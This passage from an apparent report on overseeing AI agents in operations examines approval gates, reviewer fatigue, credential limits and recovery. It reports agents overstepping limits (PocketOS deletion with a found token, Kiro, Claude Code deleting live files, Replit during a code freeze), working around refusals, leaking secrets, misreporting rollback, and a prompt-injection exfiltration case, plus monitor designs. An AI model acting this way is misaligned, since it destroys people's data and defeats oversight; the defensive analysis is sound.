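After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended. In the randomised sample alone, the first difference was 25.0 points, but the rules group had only 16 people.

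Per-action approval, the closest of the three to full supervision, did best, but the group using it still approved four in ten overreach actions. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because one of the seven overreach actions was a harmless phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the group approved. Without that call, the group approved 32% of the overreach actions. It approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet 35% of the time.

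### Why most of the overreach had a person's approval

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" rules that left the decision to the participant during the day. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that came to them as requests. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group.

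All three groups read the same plain-language descriptions, but the rules group approved 67% of its overreach requests and the per-action group only 40%. Selection could explain some of this gap, since participants who chose "never" for private data didn't receive those requests and the remaining ones went to more lenient people. It can't explain all of it, because 60% of the rules group's overreach actions ran even when those the rules settled automatically are counted.

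Yan's design can't show the cause. People who had just written rules may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. All three groups, including the one that blocked least, reported high control over the assistant.

Some people probably wanted the extras, since $12 of travel insurance is a reasonable purchase. But Yan had asked participants about some of the same actions before the session. In the rules group, people later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

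Microsoft's rule that "writes wait for approval" is an "ask" rule for every change. An operator who adopts it leaves whoever is on call to decide which changes are acceptable.

The percentages don't transfer to engineers. An on-call engineer knows what a storage volume is, can look things up, and has to deal with the consequences. But Yan's participants were presumably alert and had read the day's tasks a few minutes earlier. More than a third of the actions they saw were overreach, whereas bad requests should be much rarer in production, which probably makes them easier to miss.

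### How practitioners describe their own reviewing

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to people who do build software. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 practitioners, half of them senior, about how they handle permission requests from agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which drew 115 usable responses. Of those respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

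Asked how they handle requests, respondents could choose several answers:

- 47.7% read them carefully;
- 33.6% skim them;
- 31.8% check which file the request names;
- 20.6% approve by default.

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept making similar requests and "stopped caring". Another said there was no point using an agent to save time if it needed a click every ten seconds.

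Time pressure had a similar effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

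An engineer handling an outage faces both pressures, because customers are waiting and she may have approved the same kind of restart 20 times before. However, the study is mostly about everyday coding, where a bad edit usually wastes an afternoon. In the survey, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and people might be even more careful with live systems.

All of this is self-reported, and people tend to describe their own behavior favorably. In one survey question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

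Evidence of what people do in practice is harder to find. Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those requests may deserve approval. Salerno and colleagues also cite research on pull requests which found that changes with an AI co-author were merged faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, than changes by people alone. The AI co-authored changes might have been simpler, but the finding is still a poor sign for companies that treat the pull request as their main check on an agent.

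Even after an engineer correctly refuses a request, the agent may find another way to do the same thing. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. At the shop, an engineer might deny the deletion of volume data-07, and the agent might then try to free the same space by deleting the files on it one by one. The data would be lost even though the denied command never ran. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

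### A model of a tired reviewer

If review gets worse with repetition, an extra request has a cost even when the reviewer handles it correctly, because it uses up attention she may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, C is her capacity, and r is the probability that she stops a dangerous action at that point. With C = 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each review, to 0.9 at the 30th and 0.5 at the 50th, until it reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

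Turan applied this to 125 test actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan had labeled dangerous. An automated guard scores each action for risk. Actions above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run immediately.

If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. The best setting sends her 80 of them (64%), which reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through to 42%. The shorter queue also reduces the number of actions she handles at her lowest reliability from 61 to 16. The guard wrongly lets some dangerous actions skip her review, but her better attention to the others more than makes up for it.

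| Capacity C | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan chose the shape of the curve instead of fitting it to data from real ones. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from that choice, since any reviewer who tires quickly enough will do better with a shorter queue. The high percentages also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions and a weak guard.

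The formula assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which is too optimistic, since Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach in a session of only 18 requests. It also assumes that she never rests, which understates how well she would perform with breaks.

The number of requests matters most for an on-call engineer. If she has to approve eight changes in a night, she never reaches a capacity of 25, so under the formula it is best to send her everything. She spends most of the night at 0.2 if she has to approve each of 300 tool calls. Turan's model is therefore an argument against requiring approval for every command, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring it for a few important changes.

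Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It rated 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real engineers may differ less, but an operator who tells reviewers to "reject anything risky" should expect their decisions to depend on who is on call.

### Two cases of bad advice that people followed

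If the agent can only give advice, the engineer has to take any harmful action herself, which should give her more time to think than clicking a button to approve it. Two incidents from March 2026 show that people can still follow harmful advice.

At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent then posted its answer publicly without approval, although it was meant only for that colleague. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong. For almost two hours, staff could reach company and user data they had no permission to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and said that nobody mishandled user data.

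The agent posted its reply and made no other changes to any system. Meta's spokesperson stressed that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer labelled it and the employee's reply acknowledged it, but the label didn't prevent the incident. The spokesperson added that other checks would have prevented it. That is probably true, but an advice-only arrangement leaves those checks to the person who receives the advice. People tend to ask about things they don't know well, so they are often badly placed to judge the answer.

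*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One of them, on 5 March, kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

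Amazon blames systems that let one team's error spread too far, rather than AI. Both explanations can be right, and Amazon's is a reason to limit engineers' credentials as well as agents'. An engineer reading the wiki herself could have made the same mistake, but she might have noticed that the page was old. Its age is harder to see once an agent has restated the page in a new, confidently worded answer. Recommendations should therefore include a link to the source and its date.

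The press heard about these two cases because they went wrong. When an engineer reads bad advice and ignores it, nobody files an incident report, so the cases don't show how often engineers catch bad advice.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call this pattern automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to miss problems that the computer did not flag.

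In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those who had no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always correct contradicted it.

At the shop, an engineer makes the first kind of error if she deletes data-07 on the agent's advice even though the cloud console in front of her shows recent writes. She makes the second kind if she enlarges the disk but doesn't extend the file system, because the agent didn't mention that this was also needed.

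Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, can affect teams as well as individuals, and isn't prevented by training or instructions. This weakens the case for two of full supervision's main safeguards, senior reviewers and second approvers. If two reviewers each independently missed 40% of bad requests, only 16% would get past both. But two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake.

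Most of this research predates language models. The older aids mainly gave alarms and short recommendations, whereas an agent gives reasons and links to its evidence. These can help a careful reader find the error, but someone in a hurry may just find them convincing.

### Whether a more senior signature helps

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that, after the outages at Amazon, senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement, and in its own statement it also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

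NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a broader rule. For 90 days, engineers had to get two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems. That rule would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI, so it may be compatible with Amazon's denial.

According to the same account, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible for a disruption on 2 March that lost 120,000 orders. The outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million, more than 50 times as many, after somebody deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. It is unclear whether a reviewer would have caught the fault, but a process that people can skip under pressure protects less than one that the deployment software enforces, whether the change comes from a person or an agent.

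Some evidence on whether sign-off prevents failures in general comes from the 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, a survey of software professionals by DORA, a research programme at Google. Respondents whose organisations required approval for significant changes from someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board, were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group for software delivery. DORA also found no evidence that these approvals were associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

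That second finding weakens the case for sending every agent's change to a senior person. If outside approvers caught many bad changes, companies that use them should have fewer failed changes. But the survey can't establish cause, because companies with fragile systems or a history of outages may be more likely to add approvals. The changes in the survey were also made by people rather than agents, and those people had usually tested their work first.

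DORA recommends review by colleagues on the same team, so its findings aren't evidence against approval in general. A senior engineer who works on the order database every week counts as a peer reviewer in this sense, but a vice president or a central board doesn't. An operator should probably choose approvers primarily for how well they know the service and secondarily for rank.

### Fewer and better requests

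Supporters of approval gates can reasonably answer most of this by arguing that reviewers would pay attention again if the agent asked only about changes that matter and described them properly.

The practitioners' answers give this some support. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% look harder at requests they didn't expect. By their own account, respondents seem to divide their attention sensibly.

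Cutting the number of requests is also fairly easy in operations. In the incident Somarouthu described at AWS, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. If that held for a 300-call investigation, exempting reads from review would leave about nine requests. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still be fresh at the ninth.

Better presentation can change behaviour too. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded users clicking through about a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70.2% of Chrome's. The two browsers had different users, so the design may not explain the whole gap. But both rates are well below the more than 90% that Wang and colleagues give for such warnings.

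Yan's experiment is the best evidence against the reply, because fewer requests and more time for each didn't lead to more refusals. The automated reviewer cut the requests from 18 to ten, seven of which were overreach. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight in the group that reviewed every request, partly because the automated reviewer had already removed the easy ones. They approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group.

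Each description also gave the data, the recipient or the amount of money in plain words. But Yan kept the descriptions neutral, so they covered what the action would do without mentioning that nobody had asked for it. A data-07 request that would help the shop's engineer would list evidence against the deletion and a failed check. Yan didn't test requests like that, so the experiment is stronger evidence against reducing the number of requests as a remedy than against improving their content.

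Even a well-written request may not be enough if the reviewer approves it without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that make people think first, for example by having them decide before they see the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did, but participants liked them least, so engineers might look for ways around them. The extra step would be a nuisance for a restart, but before a deletion the approval gate could require the engineer to type what the volume contains. An engineer who can't do so would have a reason to refuse the request.

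Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be undone, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation when it can't. Of their respondents, 69.2% said they were less likely to permit deletion than other actions, and 23.4% would never permit it. The recommendation is sensible, but they haven't tested it.

A company can test its own engineers instead of relying on studies of other people. It can add a few bad requests to its approval queue and count how many the engineers refuse, with the gate set to discard these requests even if an engineer approves them. A small trial gives only a rough answer. If engineers refuse 12 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That would still be better evidence than a survey, and engineers who know that some requests are tests may read the real ones more carefully.

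## Whether credential limits hold and cover the harm

Engineers who approve an agent's actions can get tired or rush to finish. A credential limit avoids most of the problems with approvals, but it can fail in two other ways. The agent may be able to do something the operator thought the limit prevented, so the operator has to find out what the credential really allows. Or the agent may do harm with permissions it was meant to have, even when the limit holds and every permission is set correctly.

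### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs rental businesses, mostly car hire. On 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion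 took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some businesses that had signed up in the past three months were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

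More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover any more data, but it recovered more soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. It describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer has all its data again.

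Other reports differ. Techzine says PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, which matches Crane's first post but not the later outcome. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither Crane nor Railway mentions such a command, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that his account relies heavily on this explanation. The warning is fair, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what caused it. But Railway independently confirms the parts that matter to an operator, which are the token, the request and the immediate deletion.

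### A token with more reach than its owner knew

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane says they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control, and that nothing warned him of this when he created his. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to a single project and environment. He concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

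Both have a point. A token tied to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes differ in which projects they can access. Apart from logins for outside apps, he mentions none that could only manage domains, which is what PocketOS needed. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's help forum, one reply to sungkhum suggests that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file". That is sound advice, but Crane didn't know he had a production key.

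PocketOS had confined the agent's task to staging, but the agent could use any key it could read. An operator who lists only the credentials issued to an agent will therefore underestimate what it can access. The list should also include every credential in the files, settings and command history on the agent's machine.

Several limits could have changed the outcome:

| Limit | Effect on this deletion |
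|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive actions | In place, but the agent broke them |
| Token restricted to staging | Railway would have refused the request |
| Token file kept off the agent's machine | The agent would have had no token to find |
| Delay before a deletion becomes final | PocketOS could have cancelled it |

Filtering the agent's commands would have been less reliable. The agent used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, and the instruction to delete was inside the request, so a filter that looks for dangerous commands could easily have missed it.

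Microsoft's proxy protects only the credentials the operator issues. To block stray tokens too, the operator would need the proxy to refuse any request carrying a credential the proxy didn't supply.

### The Cost Explorer outage at Amazon

The dispute over an outage at AWS is also about access, although both sides present it as a dispute about AI. AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

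Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it in this case. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the result foreseeable.

Amazon responded in a public post that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it received no customer inquiries. In the post, Amazon called the event brief but didn't give a duration, dispute the 13 hours or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation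 by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

These accounts fit together fairly well. The newspaper reports that the agent inherited an engineer's permissions and nobody else had to agree, and Amazon says those permissions were wider than anyone intended. In either version, a role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented the outage. Neither account explains how the role became so broad, whether Kiro asked before deleting the environment, or whether the engineer approved the deletion.

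Amazon's comparison with other tools is right in that the role determined what was possible, whoever used it. But it overlooks the decision to delete a live environment, which an engineer would probably have hesitated to make. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident. A company would do this after a user's error too, so the timing is weak evidence against Amazon's blaming the user, although The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the two are hard to reconcile. A better reason for some scepticism about how Amazon assigns causes is a CNBC report, related by Fortune (2026), about an internal document on a later series of incidents. The document originally listed AI-assisted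 changes as a factor, but the reference disappeared before the meeting it was written for, according to the report.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving an earlier coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, and quoted Amazon as saying that it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's post then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The statements may be compatible if the incident took place outside AWS. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both the newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the December outage, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause.

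In October 2026, a Swedish broadcaster similarly blamed "the human factor" after an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a television show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Such explanations don't help an operator much, because a person always grants the access.

### A test copy linked to the live files

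An agent can also do harm where it has permission to work. Every overreach that Ji and colleagues counted happened inside the agents' own containers. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong file if the agent's permissions cover that file as well as the right one.

The allowed area is also sometimes larger than it looks. In a case from September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to repair some software by working on copies and leaving the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations. These junctions pointed to the live files.

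The agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy. The script had some protection for linked folders but not for the folders nested below them, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In 103 seconds, it deleted the 7,332 files the agent had meant to delete and 48,218 files from the live project. It also destroyed the stored history the developer could have used to restore the project files.

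The details are less certain than those of the PocketOS case because they come from one developer's Reddit post, since deleted. But people have lost files to linked folders for decades. The developer relied on an instruction and a folder name to keep the agent from changing the live files, although the agent's account could write to them. If the account had only had read access to those files, the faulty script would have stopped with an error.

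### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A permission check normally looks at one request at a time. Suppose the shop lets its agent read customer records to investigate faults, write diagnostic reports, and send those reports to the outside company that maintains its database. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but if the agent sends a report containing customer addresses, it has given customer data to another company without breaking any rule.

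*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the only sign of trouble is several steps earlier.

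An approval gate has the same weakness if it shows only the next action. To find out what reviewers need to see, the researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or deny, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
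| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface, which the researchers designed themselves, quoted the user's restriction and then stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind that statement. The interface included only facts that were also in the full log, and it didn't call the action a violation.

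Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the information may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that their design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. Only 20 people used each interface, and half the requests they saw were harmful, a far higher share than an on-call engineer would see.

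The researchers also built a monitor that can block such actions without a person. It records what the agent actually does, ignoring the agent's own description, and keeps a list of every source behind each file. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the list of sources and the recipient with the user's restrictions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". In the stricter setting the researchers tested, the gate blocks both violations and unknowns.

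The gate was tested with two small open models on 24 attack scenarios, each run five times. Without the gate, one agent carried out the harmful action in 52 of its 120 runs and the other in 58. With the gate, they did so in 6 and 7 runs. The gate also blocked some legitimate work, and each agent finished four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

In a separate test, the full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. Ordinary permissions miss these cases because a credential check has no such memory. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by tightening individual permissions unless one of the steps can be forbidden altogether.

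These results are promising, but they come from tasks of at most 15 actions. An incident agent may make hundreds of calls. Because each file inherits the sources of everything used to produce it, even sources it doesn't quote, almost every report could soon count as containing customer data. The monitor would then have to block harmless reports or rely on a person to release them. The monitor also needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers withheld part of that record, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations, and agents finished 76.7% of their harmless tasks.

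### Secrets that a read-only agent can reveal

Removing write access prevents direct changes, but an agent with read-only access can still cause a leak. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by NordLayer AI Scout, a security product. A quality-assurance engineer asked an AI assistant to examine proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

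The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside company that ran the AI model. When it later encountered a copy of the project without the file, it printed every environment variable, which exposed more passwords. It eventually recognised the mistake and advised replacing the passwords. The account does not show that anybody misused them, but the company using the assistant still had to treat them as exposed.

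Most agents send the files they read to a model provider, unless the operator runs the model itself. Read access can therefore expose data, though operators often think of it as safe. An operator may have agreed to send logs without considering what else is in the same folder.

A secret can also turn read access into write access. At PocketOS, the agent's first harmful step was to read a file. Once an advice-only agent sees an administrator's password, it stays within that limit only if it doesn't use the password or has no network route to the system that accepts it.

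The first remedy is to keep secrets separate from everything else the agent has to read. The assistant needed one token but received a file with at least four kinds of credential. The company could have supplied only that token, with permission to read the code under review.

### Limits that weaken after setup

A boundary can also become inadequate after it is set. Microsoft says it still discovers gaps in its own controls, and it recently closed one involving a server that offers the agent tools through MCP. Once an operator had approved the server, the server could quietly extend what its tools did, so the same permission could come to cover more actions. The protocol had no way to detect the change.

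Shared memory can gradually weaken a limit. Microsoft warns that someone with few permissions can teach a shared agent a behavior that it may later repeat while working for someone with more permissions. Environments built to isolate agents can also fail. TechRadar mentions in passing that in 2026 agents left their test environments and hacked other companies.

### When the sandbox is too narrow or too unlike production

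Operators can respond to these failures by tightening every limit, but limits can also block correct repairs. When Takayama tested AWS's agent, its limits blocked one. In a real outage, customers would have waited for an engineer to make the repair by hand.

A missing permission can also lead an agent to look for another route. The PocketOS agent searched for a token after a credential didn't match. Microsoft's agent acquired its own login after its token expired. The assistant that leaked passwords printed the computer's settings because it couldn't find the expected file, and Claude Code wrote its faulty cleanup script because the existing script couldn't refresh the test copy. These cases became known because they ended badly, and agents presumably stop or ask in many others. Still, a bare "access denied" seems a poor way to end a task. An operator can add to the error message an instruction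 to stop and the name of the person who can grant access. The agent may ignore this too, so the operator still has to close the other routes.

People find ways around tight limits too. If the shop's agent can enlarge the disk but lacks permission to extend the file system, the engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. may lend it her administrator role to finish the job, then forget to revoke it. After a year of such exceptions, the agent could have much broader access than its written policy allows. A better exception would cover one operation and expire automatically.

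Keeping the agent in a test environment avoids these problems only if what works there also works on the live system. Suppose the shop's staging database has 20 gigabytes of invented orders and no reporting job. Its disk will never fill up the way the real one did, so the agent can't reproduce the fault or test a repair. A repair that takes seconds on 20 gigabytes may also take hours on the full-sized database, or interrupt customers, which a test in staging wouldn't show because it has no customers.

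Making a test copy more realistic often means connecting it to the real system. PocketOS ran staging and production with the same provider, and one account-wide token could reach both. The developer's test copy contained links to the live files. In both cases, the damage reached the real system through what it shared with the copy. A safer copy would have its own account and storage, and would receive real data with personal details removed but send none back. This costs more, and the copy is out of date as soon as it is made.

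How realistic an agent's sandbox needs to be is still largely a matter of judgement. None of these accounts measures how often repairs that work in a sandbox fail in production, though an operator could fairly easily record this for its own agent.

### Fixing a boundary once

Supporters of credential limits can fairly reply to these failures that once an operator finds a gap, closing it protects against every later attempt. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and can be cancelled. The change applies to all its customers, whether a person or an agent requests the deletion. By contrast, an engineer who learns to distrust a certain kind of request can help only when she is on call.

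Suppose an agent tries to delete something important ten times in a year. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action let a permanent deletion through 35% of the time. At that rate, three or four of the ten deletions would go ahead. A permission with an unnoticed gap would allow the first deletion but block the other nine if the operator then closed the gap.

The comparison makes the permission look better than it is in two ways. It assumes the company can survive the first deletion, which was in some doubt at PocketOS for about three days. It also assumes the fix covers every route to the same effect. When the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, but the API didn't. Abdelwahab calls the route the agent used a "legacy endpoint".

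Operators can look for such gaps before an agent finds them. The shop could create a worthless storage volume and try to delete it with the agent's credential through the provider's website, command-line tool and API. It could repeat the test whenever the provider, the tools or the agent's role changes, and search the agent's machine for other credentials at the same time. This test would have shown PocketOS what its domain token could do, but only if someone had included that token.

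## Whether the damage can be undone

The advice-only role relies on a recovery plan to repair mistakes. Full supervision and sandboxed credentials need one too, because approval gates and credential limits let some mistakes through.

### Four kinds of undo

How much a recovery plan can do depends on what the agent affected:

| What undo means | Example | What the company still loses |
|---|---|---|
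| Exact reversal | Setting a configuration value back | Whatever went wrong while the wrong value was live |
| Restore with loss | Recovering a deleted database from a backup | Changes since the backup, and the hours the restore takes |
| Compensation | Refunding a customer whom the agent charged twice | The cost of putting it right, and some goodwill |
| None | Leaking customer data or sending a message | Everything that follows from it |

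Zhai and colleagues' "compensable" class covers both the second and third rows. The difference between those rows matters to an operator because a restore needs a backup made in advance, whereas a refund needs a person or program with the authority to pay it.

Bindschaedler warns that his labels describe how to recover from an action and don't make it safe, since a reversible action can do harm before it is reversed. Compensation can also fail partway through. If a step fails, his trusted program records the failure and alerts the engineers, but doesn't try to compensate for it. They may then find the system still broken, but in a different way than before.

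A single action can have both reversible and irreversible effects. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Removing the database is easy, but that doesn't recover the money already spent.

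### How often the damage is permanent

The best available count is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm.

The researchers analysed the impact of the 207 incidents and attacks. Among those where the report made clear whether the user could recover, the outcomes were:

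| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover, for example from version control | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Partly lost | 17% |
| Entirely lost | 23% |

So 40% involved some permanent loss. That is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general, because people are more likely to post about a loss they couldn't repair. It may also be too high for production databases, which companies tend to back up more carefully than developers back up their own machines. Al Hasan and Biswas found data loss in 170 of their 547 reports, but they don't say how many of those users got the data back.

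The study by Zhong and colleagues is more useful for deciding what a recovery plan should cover. Overwriting made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39% and leaks 17%, so protection against deletion alone would miss more than half. In 42% of cases, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, where the project's version history doesn't help. The operator also can't count on the agent to report the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was described, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

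One figure for companies looks much worse: 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action in a survey cited in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The survey comes from Kore.ai, which sells software for building and governing agents. Kore.ai's own summary, *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026), instead reports that 82% of companies had an agent take a consequential action in production, and that nearly 80% "of those actions" needed a costly manual reversal.

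A survey of managers is a poor way to measure a share of actions, which differs from a share of respondents. If Kore.ai meant nearly 80% of the companies in that 82%, the figure would be about 65% of all respondents. According to the *Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), all 408 leaders in the sample already ran agents in production. eCommerceNews gives the margin of error as 3 points, although a random sample of that size would have a margin of nearly 5. The survey suggests that many managers remember reversing something an agent did, but the 79% shouldn't be used as the rate at which agent actions are reversed.

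### Two deleted production databases

In July 2025, a Replit agent ran unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin wrote on X at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

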